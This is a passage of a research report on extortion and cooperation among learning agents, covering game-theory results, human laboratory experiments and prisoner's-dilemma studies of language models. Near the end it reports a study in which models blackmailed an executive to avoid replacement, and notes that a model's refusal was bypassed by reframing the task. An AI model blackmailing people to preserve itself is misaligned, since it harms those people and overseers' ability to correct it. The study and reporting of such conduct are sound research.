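A learner can also resist exploitation by having different aims. McAvoy and colleagues designed a fair learner that accepts changes to its strategy if they raise the two players' total payoff. If one player is doing much better than the other, it instead accepts changes that narrow the gap. When it played a naive learner, most pairs ended in mutual cooperation, even if both started by always defecting. Two naive learners that started that way kept defecting. The fair learner occasionally tries cooperating because this raises the total, and once its cooperation depends on the other's behaviour, even a selfish partner gains by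 cooperating.

Whether fair learners would spread depends on how quickly learning rules change relative to strategies. Selfish learning did better when players changed both about equally often, but fair learners took over in many games when learning rules changed more slowly. The slower case is probably closer to software agents, which may adjust their behaviour every day but keep the same training method for months. But a fair learner has to know what the other side earns, and trading partners often hide their costs.

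### Guarantees for the learner

Some learning algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to perform well. An algorithm's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always taking the best fixed action. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round approaches zero.

A no-regret guarantee doesn't protect a purchaser from extortion. Suppose the seller always delays after a refusal, and each refusal adds $30 to the purchaser's regret. Once the purchaser's average regret has fallen to 30 cents a day, it can have refused on at most one day in a hundred. The guarantee in effect requires it to give in, because regret is measured against how the purchaser would have done facing the same seller policy. This doesn't account for the possibility that the seller would have dropped the policy if it never worked.

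Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved a general version of this. A game's Stackelberg value is the most a player can get by committing to a strategy in advance when the other player responds with its best reply. A player who knows the game can earn an average payoff arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner. In zero-sum games, the player can't do better than this value.

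In other games, some no-regret learners give away even more. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proves that no-swap-regret learners, which meet a stricter standard, avoid this. Such a learner also does about as well as it would have if it had switched from one action to another every time it chose the first, such as paying on every day it had refused. In a finite game with no hidden information, no opponent can keep earning more than the Stackelberg value from this learner, although the excess may take a long time to disappear. This guarantee requires stronger conditions in games with hidden information or several moves in sequence.

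Learners that the paper calls "not manipulable" can still be extorted. With a fixed premium, the late-delivering seller's Stackelberg value already includes the $50 it collects every day. The stricter guarantee only stops the seller from extracting more by cleverly changing its behaviour.

Finding the best way to exploit a learner is harder when the exploiter doesn't know the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that no method works against every possible no-regret learner, but gives methods that work if the exploiter knows more about the learner's algorithm. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the number of rounds the exploiter needs grows exponentially with the number of actions against some common no-regret learners. In the same game, the number grows much more slowly against no-swap-regret learners, which are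 safer in general but settle on their best reply more reliably.

### More than two players

Meulemans, Weis and their colleagues trained agents in groups or pools, but the agents played in pairs. Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, tested opponent shaping in games where three, four or five agents play together. They used SHAPER, a simplified relative of M-FOS that Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, had developed for two players.

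A single SHAPER agent exploited its naive co-players in every three-player game. With more players, its success varied and its advantage over ordinary learning shrank. It had the most trouble in games where cooperation benefits players only if enough of them cooperate. Souly and colleagues suggest that shaping may not work well as the number of players becomes very large.

One likely reason is that a player in such a game makes a single move that affects everyone. If one of four co-players defects, SHAPER can't punish it without also punishing the other three. But a seller with 300 customers can delay one customer's delivery and send the rest on time. The decline from three players to five may therefore be weak evidence about extortion in pairwise trade.

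Adding more SHAPER agents didn't always help either. In the group version of the prisoner's dilemma, total payoffs were highest when about a third of the players were SHAPER agents. When they were the majority, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that the group did worse. In a game where only one player has to cooperate for everyone to benefit, adding SHAPER agents raised total payoffs because they could more easily push the work onto a naive learner. The SHAPER agents trained together as a group, unlike agents from competing companies.

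Newer methods may handle large groups better. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes one, Advantage Alignment, that works with more than two agents and in games with continuous choices and hidden information.

The results for no-regret learners also change when there is a third player. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a player facing two no-regret learners earns strictly less than the Stackelberg value. The paper proves a weaker guarantee that holds for any number of learners, even if their actions become correlated.

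In pairwise trade, whether a learner keeps separate records for each counterparty may matter more. Suppose all 300 sellers ask a purchaser for a $50 premium, but only one of them delays deliveries after a refusal. A purchaser with separate records learns to pay that seller and refuse the others. A purchaser that learns one rule for all sellers finds that refusing costs it an average of 27 cents per demand, far less than the premium, so it refuses everyone, and the extortioner loses $20 a day without collecting the premium.

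The single rule stops protecting the purchaser if more than 62.5 per cent of the sellers punish refusals. The purchaser then learns to pay all 300 sellers, including those that would have shipped on time anyway.

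## Laboratory experiments with people

An agent that seeks only to increase its own payoff learns to give in to an extortioner whose strategy never changes. People are less predictable, and in the first laboratory test many refused to give in even though refusing cost them money.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 biology students in Germany each play 60 rounds against a computer program. According to McAvoy and colleagues, who later reanalysed the data, the students knew only that they would face the same opponent for many rounds. Each player got €0.30 if both cooperated and €0.10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got €0.50 and the cooperator nothing. The students faced one of four programs:

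| Program | Factor | Students | Program's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 3 | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mildly extortionate | 1.5 | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mildly generous | 1.5 | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strongly generous | 3 | 16 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, as the theorem predicts, and the generous programs scored less than theirs. But the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones, because people cooperated with them in 68 per cent of rounds, compared with 34 per cent with the extortionate programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing a generous program.

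Each drop of ten percentage points in a student's cooperation cost the strongly extortionate program 2.9 cents per round and the student 1.1 cents. Hilbe and colleagues call this refusal to cooperate costly punishment. The program lost about 2.6 times as much as the student, which is close to the ratio researchers typically use when they let people pay to fine each other.

Hilbe and colleagues doubt that the students simply needed more time to learn that cooperation paid, because the generous programs were just as complicated as the extortionate ones and offered similar rewards for cooperating. In the long run, a student who switched from always defecting to always cooperating would gain about 9 cents per round against the strongly extortionate program and about 8 cents against the strongly generous one. More than half of the students also said afterwards that equality had affected their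 decisions.

However, cooperation was harder to learn with the extortioner. It defected in the first round and never cooperated after mutual defection, so a student who also started by defecting had to give up 10 cents before getting anything back, and then had only a 54 per cent chance of a return in the next round. A student who cooperated with a generous program from the start got 30 cents every time. Even a player interested only in money might therefore have learned to cooperate faster with the generous program. The students also tended to copy their opponent, cooperating 81 per cent of the time after it had cooperated and 22 per cent otherwise. This habit alone would reduce cooperation with an extortioner, even if nobody noticed that the split was unfair.

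### Longer games against a known machine

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students at Zhejiang University in China, using the two strong programs and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some students played about 60 rounds and others about 500. The researchers told half of them that they were playing a fixed computer program and the other half only that they had a fixed opponent. With 32 students facing each program in each condition, the programs compared as follows:

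| | Told "fixed opponent" | Told "fixed computer program" |
|---|---|---|
| **60 rounds** | Generous program earned more | No significant difference |
| **500 rounds** | Generous program earned more | Extortionate program earned more |

In the long games against a known program, the extortioner averaged 2.94 per round and the generous program 2.26. Students cooperated about equally with both (68 and 65 per cent), so the extortioner earned more by taking a larger share of the payoffs. The ratios that the programs enforce imply that the extortioner's opponents averaged about 1.65 and the generous program's opponents about 2.75.

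More time alone did not increase cooperation. When students didn't know that they faced a program, their cooperation with the extortioner fell over the 500 rounds, though it should have risen if they had only needed practice.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. Students who knew about the program were more willing to cooperate after it defected. But people may also refuse to cooperate as a way to bargain. Bargaining is pointless against a fixed program, so even someone who doesn't care about fairness has reason to give in to it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because, although both groups heard the word "fixed", some students may have taken "fixed opponent" to mean the same person throughout. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat a human who never changed strategy the same way as a computer.

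The distinction matters for software, which has no reason to resent an unfair split unless its training gives it one.

### The power to replace a partner

In both experiments the extortioner was a program. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, asked when people would extort each other. They had 167 students play 60 rounds with the same payoffs as in 2014. In each group, one student played separate games against two partners. In 29 groups, this student could also replace a partner every ten rounds with a student who was waiting and earning nothing. The other 17 groups had no replacements.

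Thirteen of the 29 students with this power became extortioners, compared with one of the 17 without it. Students counted as extortioners if they cooperated at least 10 per cent less than their partners and the more cooperative partner still earned more than the less cooperative one. Extortioners averaged 27.1 cents per round from each game, while their partners averaged 16.1. In groups where the more powerful student didn't extort, both sides averaged 22.1.

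The extortioners returned only about 43 per cent of their partners' cooperative moves. At that rate, a partner who always cooperated would earn about 13 cents per round, barely more than the 10 cents from mutual defection. Refusing to cooperate would therefore have cost little if the partner could have kept playing. But partners who cooperated half the time or less had a 51 per cent chance of losing their place, compared with 17 per cent for the rest, and anyone who lost it earned nothing for at least ten rounds. Most of the few partners who resisted an extortioner soon lost their place.

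The gain from extortion may be overstated because students with unusually compliant partners were more likely to fit the definition of an extortioner. The difference between 13 in 29 and 1 in 17 doesn't have this problem, because the researchers decided which groups allowed replacement.

This kind of extortion doesn't depend on human feelings. The threat is credible because losing a place in the game is worse than mutual defection, and the extortioner loses nothing by replacing a partner when somebody else is waiting. A platform with a queue of sellers has the same power over the software agents that sell through it. In the earlier models of partner choice, the option to leave protected victims, but in this experiment only the stronger side had it. Even so, 16 of the 29 students with the power to extort didn't use it, though a program that maximises its earnings would have no reason to hold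 back.

### Bonuses for beating the other side

Extortion can also be profitable if someone outside the game rewards it. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had 102 students play the same game in pairs and analysed 49 rounds. In 18 pairs, only one student could win a €10 bonus, by earning at least 10 per cent more than the other. In another 18 pairs, either student could win the bonus, and 15 pairs had no such bonus.

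| | No bonus | One student could win it | Either could win it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds in which both defected | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Earnings per round, without the bonus | 23.1 cents | 18.9 cents | 19.0 cents |

At 18.9 cents a round, a student made about €9.30 from the whole game, so winning the bonus more than doubled their earnings.

When only one student could win the bonus, ten of the 18 eligible students won it. Their partners often defected in protest. Even so, in all but one of these pairs, the student who behaved like an extortioner returned cooperation less often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. Without the bonus, these students would have earned less than the generous players in the pairs that had no bonus to win.

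Becks and Milinski acknowledge that this was not extortion in the strict mathematical sense. They also identified extortioners partly by whether those players had outscored their partners, so the averages in the table are stronger evidence than the behaviour of this selected group.

The bonus made it worthwhile to earn less as long as the other player earned less still, so people could behave this way without being spiteful. A developer who rewards a negotiating agent for beating its counterparty creates the same incentive. The main harm to the agent might come later, if counterparties can choose whom to deal with. Students rated whether they would play with the same partner again on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players received an average of 2.0, and extortioners received 5.1 when only the extortioners could win the bonus.

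### Exploitation with a good record

In a large market, agents may rarely meet the same counterparty twice. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) studied this case in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, using a trust game in which players changed partners every round. The first player is like a buyer who decides whether to trust a seller, and the second is like a seller who decides whether to deliver in full. On average, the buyer earns more by trusting than by not trusting as long as the seller delivers in full more than a quarter of the time.

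In one version of the experiment, buyers saw how often the seller had delivered in all previous rounds, and in the other they saw only the seller's last move. Each side got 4 per round if the buyer always trusted and the seller always delivered. By cheating some of the time, 10 of 29 sellers averaged more than 4 when buyers could see the full record, but none of 27 did when buyers saw only the last move. Players also chose a simple program to play for them, and 17 of 29 sellers then got more than 4 with the full record, compared with none of 27 with only the last move.

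When a seller delivers three times out of four, many buyers who see only its last move will refuse to trust it after a failure. The seller looks fairly reliable on its full record, and trusting it is still a buyer's most profitable choice. Every buyer in the study whose tolerance for cheating could be classified accepted some cheating. About a fifth would trust a seller that delivered only a quarter of the time, which left the buyer with almost no gain.

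D'Arcangelo and colleagues call this extortion, but it is exploitation as this report uses the term, because the sellers didn't punish anyone for refusing. The result complicates the case for shared records as a defence, since an agent can also use its record to show that it is just reliable enough to be worth trusting. Software buyers designed only to maximise their earnings would probably trust such a seller too, because doing so is profitable.

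The higher figure for programs does not necessarily show that people exploit others more when software acts for them. Sellers using programs could choose only delivery rates of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, so those who wanted to cheat slightly had to choose 75. When sellers made each decision themselves, some chose to deliver 95 per cent of the time.

### Choosing someone to act for you

People choose trading agents to act for them, much as voters choose representatives. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) studied how people choose representatives, using a game modelled on climate negotiations with 630 students.

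Each player started with €40 and could put up to €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed half of all its money, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone faced a 90 per cent chance of losing the rest. The experiment had 15 groups of six players, 15 groups of 18, and 15 groups of 18 split into six "countries" of three. Each country had one representative, who made all its contributions. Every group played three games. The computer picked the representatives for the first game at random, and the countries elected them for the next two.

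After the first game, the representatives who won re-election had contributed less than those who lost. In the election after the second game, past contributions no longer made a significant difference. But in most groups candidates could also make written pledges, and those who pledged less than their fair share did better in that election. Representatives generally kept these pledges. Of the 42 times that voters re-elected a selfish representative, meaning one who had contributed less than a fair share, the representative was selfish again 34 times.

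Selfish representatives profited because others made up the difference. Fair representatives covered the whole shortfall in four of the 15 groups in the first game and in ten by the third. A fair player with €20 left should add another €2 if the group would otherwise miss its target, because missing it means an expected loss of €18. Refusing to make up for a selfish player costs much less in the prisoner's dilemma, which may be why people refused more often there.

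Milinski and colleagues call the selfish players extortioners. This stretches the term, because a player who contributes little and hopes that others will pay isn't necessarily threatening anyone, and also loses money if they don't. Playing selfishly also worked less well in large groups. In groups of 18 whose players decided for themselves, fair players covered the shortfall in only seven of 15 groups, even in the third game. In the evolutionary models of group games, by contrast, larger groups favoured extortion.

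The voting is the most relevant part for trading agents because people still choose which agents to use. Voters who had pledged to be selfish chose selfish candidates 71 per cent of the time, and those who had pledged to be fair chose fair candidates 79 per cent of the time. Some users would therefore probably want an agent that takes more than its share, while others would avoid one.

But the voters could see every contribution and read the pledges. A user who compares two purchasing agents may see only which one saved more money, and could unknowingly choose an extortioner. Fair-minded users can influence the market only if they can see how an agent got its results.

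Simply acting for others may also make people less cooperative. In the first game, before anyone had voted, representatives contributed less than players in groups of six who played for themselves. Five of the 15 groups with representatives reached the target, compared with nine of the 15 groups of six.

### Do people punish machines?

Language models are less predictable than the fixed programs in these experiments, and people can talk to them. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 126 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. They told participants that they were playing an AI. Each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round, and the payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0 points. Some participants chatted with the model before every round, and others only at the start of each game. The comparison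 came from an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which 108 people played one another. Average cooperation rates were:

| | First three games | Last three games |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat at the start of each game** | | |
| Person and AI | 79% | 83% |
| Two people | 60% | 94% |
| **Chat before every round** | | |
| Person and AI | 83% | 82% |
| Two people | 74% | 99% |

People cooperated readily with the model but didn't come to trust it the way they trusted other people. Anwar and Georgalos also estimated that, in the last three games with chat only at the start, about 49 per cent of participants facing the model played grim trigger, which cooperates until the other side defects once and then always defects. Only 26 per cent of those facing a person did, and most of the others used the more forgiving tit-for-tat.

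This evidence suggests that people are quicker to punish a language model than a person, whereas in Wang's experiment they were more lenient once they knew they faced a machine. The two results may be compatible, because a language model that talks and reacts might respond to punishment, unlike a fixed program. The harsher strategies could also reflect caution, since grim trigger protects a player who doesn't expect the other side to cooperate again.

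The evidence for harsher punishment is also weak. Across all seven games, the estimated share of grim trigger was almost the same against the model as against people (56 and 53 per cent). The two experiments took place separately, with chats of different lengths. The model mostly returned cooperation and wasn't trying to extort anyone, so Anwar and Georgalos didn't test whether people would give in to a language model that tried to extort them. They cite Chugunova and Sele's review of 138 papers, which found that people react less emotionally to machines and cooperate with them less. People might therefore feel less spite towards a machine that extorts them, but they might also trust machines less even when they aren't being extorted.

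The emotions a machine displays may also affect how much people cooperate with it. *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* describes an earlier experiment by de Melo and Terada, in which people played against tit-for-tat. They cooperated more when the other player showed joy after mutual cooperation than when it showed joy after exploiting them. An extortionate agent might therefore get more cooperation from people by sounding friendly, without offering better terms.

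### What changes when the target feels no resentment

The generous programs earned more than the strongly extortionate one in 2014 because people refused to always cooperate with it, even though they would have earned more by cooperating. A player who wanted only money and had enough time to learn would always cooperate. The strongly extortionate program would then earn about 37 cents per round, compared with 30 for the generous programs.

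The target doesn't have to give in completely for this to happen. The extortioner earned about 10 cents per round from someone who never cooperated, plus 2.9 cents for every ten percentage points of cooperation. A cooperation rate of about 47 per cent would have matched the 23.7 cents that the strongly generous program actually earned, and about 69 per cent would have matched the 30 cents from full mutual cooperation. The students in the long games against a known program cooperated 68 per cent of the time, and the extortioner earned almost as much as each player would have earned from full mutual cooperation.

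The 2014 result is weak evidence that software agents will earn more from generosity than from extortion within a single relationship. An extortioner would probably do well against purchasing agents that learn from their earnings and can't leave. This doesn't undermine the evolutionary results, which depend on payoffs and don't assume a human sense of fairness.

Software could still refuse to give in for reasons other than resentment, such as bargaining for better terms or following a fixed rule from its developer. But people in the experiments resisted without anyone having designed them to, and they kept resisting even though it lowered their earnings. An agent that did the same might lose its users to one that gave in and earned more. Language models may have learned some of this resistance from human writing, but only tests of the models themselves can show how much.

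## Controlled experiments with language-model agents

The most direct test of language models repeats the 2014 experiment with models in place of the students. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had five models play the prisoner's dilemma against the same four programs, two extortionate and two generous. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program, and was told the number of rounds and instructed to maximise its total score. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in Press and Dyson.

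All five models are small (7 to 12 billion parameters) and open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The other two are ordinary instruction-tuned models, which answer more directly.

Jung and colleagues measured how well each model adapted in two ways. The partner gap is how much more often a model cooperated with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones. The exploitation drop is how much less often it cooperated after the program had defected against its cooperation than after both had cooperated. In percentage points, the results were:

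| Model | Type | Partner gap | Exploitation drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 33 | 47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | 7 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −12 | −28 |

The DeepSeek model's partner gap was closest to that of the 2014 students, which was 34 points. Llama did the opposite of what people did, cooperating more with the extortionate programs than with the generous ones, and more often after a program had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

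Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models comply passively, which leaves them open to exploitation, while reasoning models pursue short-term gains. The averages for the two types support this, but the individual models fit less well. Olmo, a reasoning model, adapted less than Gemma. With only three models of one type and two of the other, the difference could easily come from the particular models tested rather than their type.

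Some of the evidence for short-term thinking comes from what Qwen wrote before choosing. In one game it assumed that the program would cooperate with some probability p, calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and defected. This treats p as fixed, although the program's next move depends on what Qwen does now. The same calculation favors defecting against the generous programs too, but Qwen cooperated with those far more often, so its play looks more like tit-for-tat than pure short-term calculation.

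### What refusal costs a model

Based on the programs' published probabilities, a model that always cooperated against the strongly extortionate program would score about 55 points on average over 30 rounds, and one that always defected would score 30. Against the strongly generous program, the scores would be 90 and about 69. Always cooperating would therefore earn about 25 more points than always defecting against the extortionate program, and about 21 more against the generous one.

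A model that maximized only its own score should cooperate with both programs until the last round, so its partner gap and exploitation drop would both be close to zero. Low values on these measures are therefore hard to interpret, since they could come from a model that has found its best reply, one that cooperates with everybody, or one that ignores the other side's moves. High values mean that the model refuses extortion as people do, even though refusing lowers its own score.

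Passive compliance may be the better policy for a model stuck with a program that will never change, but it also rewards extortion. The strongly extortionate program would earn about 113 points from a model that always cooperated, while the generous program would earn 90. The same extortionate program would earn only 30 from a model that always defected. The extortionate programs earned little from the reasoning models among the five, because those games mostly ended close to mutual defection.

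When Jung and colleagues reminded Qwen in one sentence that the best move in a single round might not lead to the highest total, its partner gap rose from 53 to 80 points because it kept cooperating with the generous programs for longer. Its cooperation with the extortionate programs collapsed quickly with or without the reminder, even though accepting the extortioner's terms would have raised its total. The same reminder made little difference to Llama. Developers might want an instruction that makes an agent more cooperative with fair partners and no easier to extort, but so far this one has worked on only one small model, in one wording.

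### Reputation and company

Jung and colleagues also tested how models treat strangers in single-round games, showing each model the other player's recent moves and public score, which ranged from −5 to +5. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. When models learned that their own choice would go on a public record, reasoning models cooperated 12 percentage points more often and instruction-tuned models 4 points more often.

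These results are more encouraging than those of CoopEval, in which information about past behaviour slightly reduced cooperation. One possible reason is that Jung and colleagues gave the models a ready-made score, so the models had less to interpret. But that score fell by one for every defection, no matter who it was against, so an agent would lose a point for refusing an extortioner just as it would for cheating.

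In another test, five copies of a model played one another in pairs, and two of the five had instructions to cooperate persistently and forgive occasional defections. With those two present, the other three copies cooperated more often than they did otherwise if the model was Qwen (by 14 points) or DeepSeek (by 12), and less often if it was Llama (by 11) or Gemma (by 9). Adding dependable cooperators to a market might therefore encourage some models to cooperate and others to exploit the cooperators.

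### When strategies spread by copying

Instead of letting a model choose each move, users can ask it to write a complete strategy in advance, which they can inspect and test before using. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each style of prompt. The strategies then played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, noise reversed each move with a probability of 10 per cent.

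With a basic prompt and no noise, GPT-4o's strategies earned the following per round:

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| **Cooperative** | 1.55 | 3.00 |

Neutral strategies played almost exactly like cooperative ones. Both usually opened with cooperation and then followed something close to tit-for-tat.

An aggressive strategy beats a cooperative one in a match, as an extortioner would. Extortioners are easy to replace because two of them end up defecting against each other, earning only 1 each per round in this game. The aggressive strategies don't have this weakness. Two of them earn 1.81 each, more than a cooperative strategy earns against them. In a population of 12, a lone cooperative agent among aggressive ones would average 1.55 to their 1.84, and a lone aggressive agent among cooperative ones would average 2.09 to their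 2.87. Whichever attitude is already common has the advantage, so the outcome depends heavily on the market's starting mix.

Willis and colleagues simulated selection among 12 agents. In each step, a copy of one agent replaced a randomly chosen one, and agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. A run ended when only one attitude was left. They ran each set-up 100 times, either with four agents of each attitude or with eight aggressive agents and two of each other kind. If payoffs made no difference, the aggressive attitude would win 33 per cent of runs from the balanced start and 67 per cent from the aggressive one. It actually won:

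| Model and prompt | Balanced start | Balanced start, noise | Aggressive start | Aggressive start, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, after criticising its own draft | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, game described as a real situation | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude, basic | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude, after criticising its own draft | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |

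Aggressive strategies did worse than chance in every case but one, where the four-point difference could easily be luck over 100 runs. Cooperative and neutral strategies split the remaining wins fairly evenly.

Claude wrote less effective aggressive strategies than GPT-4o did. With the basic prompt and no noise, Claude's aggressive strategies earned 1.42 against its cooperative ones, which earned 1.41, so the aggression hurt both sides about equally. Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies made the aggressive ones cooperate more and earn higher payoffs. This worries Willis and colleagues because it reduces a disadvantage that otherwise limits aggression.

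Noise usually helped the aggressive attitude, and the payoffs suggest this was because luck had more influence on which agents got copied. With noise, aggressive strategies earned less than the other two kinds against every kind of opponent, but the differences were mostly smaller than without noise. In nine of the ten comparisons in the table, noise moved the result closer to what chance alone would produce. This explanation is simpler than Willis and colleagues' suggestion that noise hides aggression because the other side can't tell a deliberate defection from a mistake.

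The experiment probably understates how well selection can find a profitable form of aggression. Each agent drew a new strategy from its attitude's set of 25 before every match, so selection could favour an attitude but not the best strategy within it. Users in a real market would copy the strategy that made the most money. The aggressive strategies were also not necessarily extortionate, because many simply defected too much.

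### Which model gets selected

Users can also switch from one model to another. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied this with a version of the climate game that Milinski and colleagues used. Six players with 40 units each again had ten rounds to reach a target of half their combined money, or risk losing what they had left. This time the researchers varied the risk from zero to certainty. The five commercial models in the study are the kind that companies might plausibly use for large numbers of agents. When six copies of one model played together, the results were:

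| Model | Average contribution at 10% and 90% risk (an equal share is 20) | Games that reached the target, all risk levels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 100% |

Qwen typically paid its share for nine rounds and then paid nothing in the last. One such player can make a group miss its target if the group has no surplus to cover the shortfall. Five copies of Gemini and one of Qwen reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen still earned more than the other players in its group, because all players in a group face the same risk of losing their savings and the player that has contributed least has the most left.

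Huynh and colleagues used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread most if agents copied those that earned more. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, it was Qwen. At a risk of 90 per cent, groups in the resulting population would reach the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent if users picked models at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, Gemini would spread most when the risk was 50 or 90 per cent. The switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred once the population reached seven or eight agents. At a risk of 10 per cent, where meeting the target isn't worth the cost, Qwen would spread most in both populations.

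This matches what the evolutionary models predict for extortioners, including the danger of picking a language model by its results in one small test. However, the winners changed when payoffs had only a weak effect on copying and when the researchers removed some of the candidates.

Qwen made no threats, and its missed contributions don't look calculated. It skipped its last-round contribution as often when the group needed it as when the others had already covered the target. But selection depends on earnings, so a model can spread by exploiting others even if exploitation is not a goal in its reasoning.

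Grok was the closest to an unconditional cooperator, and it kept contributing long after the target was assured. Most of the other models contributed less when their group included more copies of Grok. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units in a group with five copies. Extortion can persist among unconditional cooperators even in a large population, so a popular model with this habit would affect the whole market. The habit may be fragile, though, since one rewording of the instructions cut Grok's average contribution from 35 to 21.

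Huynh and colleagues also summarise two other studies from 2026 in which strategies spread by copying. Willis and a different group of co-authors had language models write strategies for a simpler version of the climate game. Copying the more successful strategies led larger groups to act selfishly, which left everyone worse off. Celiktemel and colleagues found that prompts evolved by individual success collapsed into defection, while prompts stayed cooperative when whole groups competed. Both studies fit the earlier finding that large groups are less protective than large populations that interact in pairs.

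### A few persistent defectors

Population size also affects how far the damage from one bad agent can spread. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed 104 agents on a network where each had six neighbours on average. Every agent played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each neighbour. In one condition, the researchers told five agents to exploit trust and never forgive, and these agents always defected in the published examples. The other agents could see which neighbour they were playing and what had happened in their last three rounds together, and they kept a short private memory.

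Cooperation across all agents fell from 95 to 83 per cent with GPT-5.5 and from 78 to 65 per cent with GLM-4.7. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average payoff dropped by more than 30 per cent.

Much of the fall in cooperation would have happened even if the five defectors had affected only their own games. They made about 5 per cent of all moves. If their neighbours also stopped cooperating with them after the first round, the two effects together would account for about two thirds of the fall with GPT-5.5 and about half with GLM-4.7. The rest of the fall suggests that some agents became less cooperative towards neighbours who had done nothing wrong. One possible reason is that several agents wrote in their memories that cooperation in general felt unsafe, and carried this note into their games with everyone else.

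These defectors weren't extortioners, since they offered their neighbours no reason to comply. An extortioner that returned some cooperation might cause less alarm and last longer. Chen and colleagues didn't vary the number of defectors in this game. They varied the number of disruptive agents only in a simulated financial crisis, where extremists urged others to withdraw their savings. One extremist among 104 agents moved opinions by 2.80 points on a seven-point scale, and ten moved them by 2.83.

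Chen and colleagues measured the change from a survey taken before the agents had interacted, and they had no comparison group that discussed the crisis without extremists. The shift may therefore have come largely from the discussion itself, which would also explain why ten extremists had almost the same effect as one. So the result does not establish that a single bad agent is enough to cause the shift. The prisoner's dilemma results are more reliable because they do include a comparison group of this kind.

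### Threats in words

Agents in these games cannot put threats into words. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested whether language models would make such threats while managing email at a fictional company. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive dropped the plan.

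The blackmail in these tests is extortion in the full sense, and the models resorted to it without being told to threaten anyone. But each test involved a single agent and a human target it had never traded with, and the agent was trying to avoid being replaced, not to earn money. The tests don't show whether an agent would keep making threats as part of its business, or whether another agent would give in. A model that refuses to write a blackmail message might still learn to delay deliveries whenever a trading partner rejects its demands, because no single delay looks like blackmail.

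How a task is described can determine whether a model will act aggressively. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused when Willis and colleagues asked for an aggressive strategy in a story about academics who could share or hide their findings. Moving the story to commercial engineering solved this problem.

### How far to trust games with language models

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number changes nothing about which strategy is best, so a player that cares only about payoffs should play the same way. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tried this with five commercial models. They used ten scales, from a hundredth of the original payoffs to a thousand times as much, and ran 10,000 games of ten rounds in five languages. Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different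 models. The size of the effect also depended on the language. (The Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the model to maximise its reward, so some of the differences between languages may come from that contradiction.)

When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini did the reverse. These results may be partly due to the game's story, a criminal interrogation in which a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police. Han and colleagues conclude that a cooperation rate isn't a fixed trait of a model. If a model refuses an extortioner who takes three points out of four in a test, that is weak evidence that it would refuse a $50 premium.

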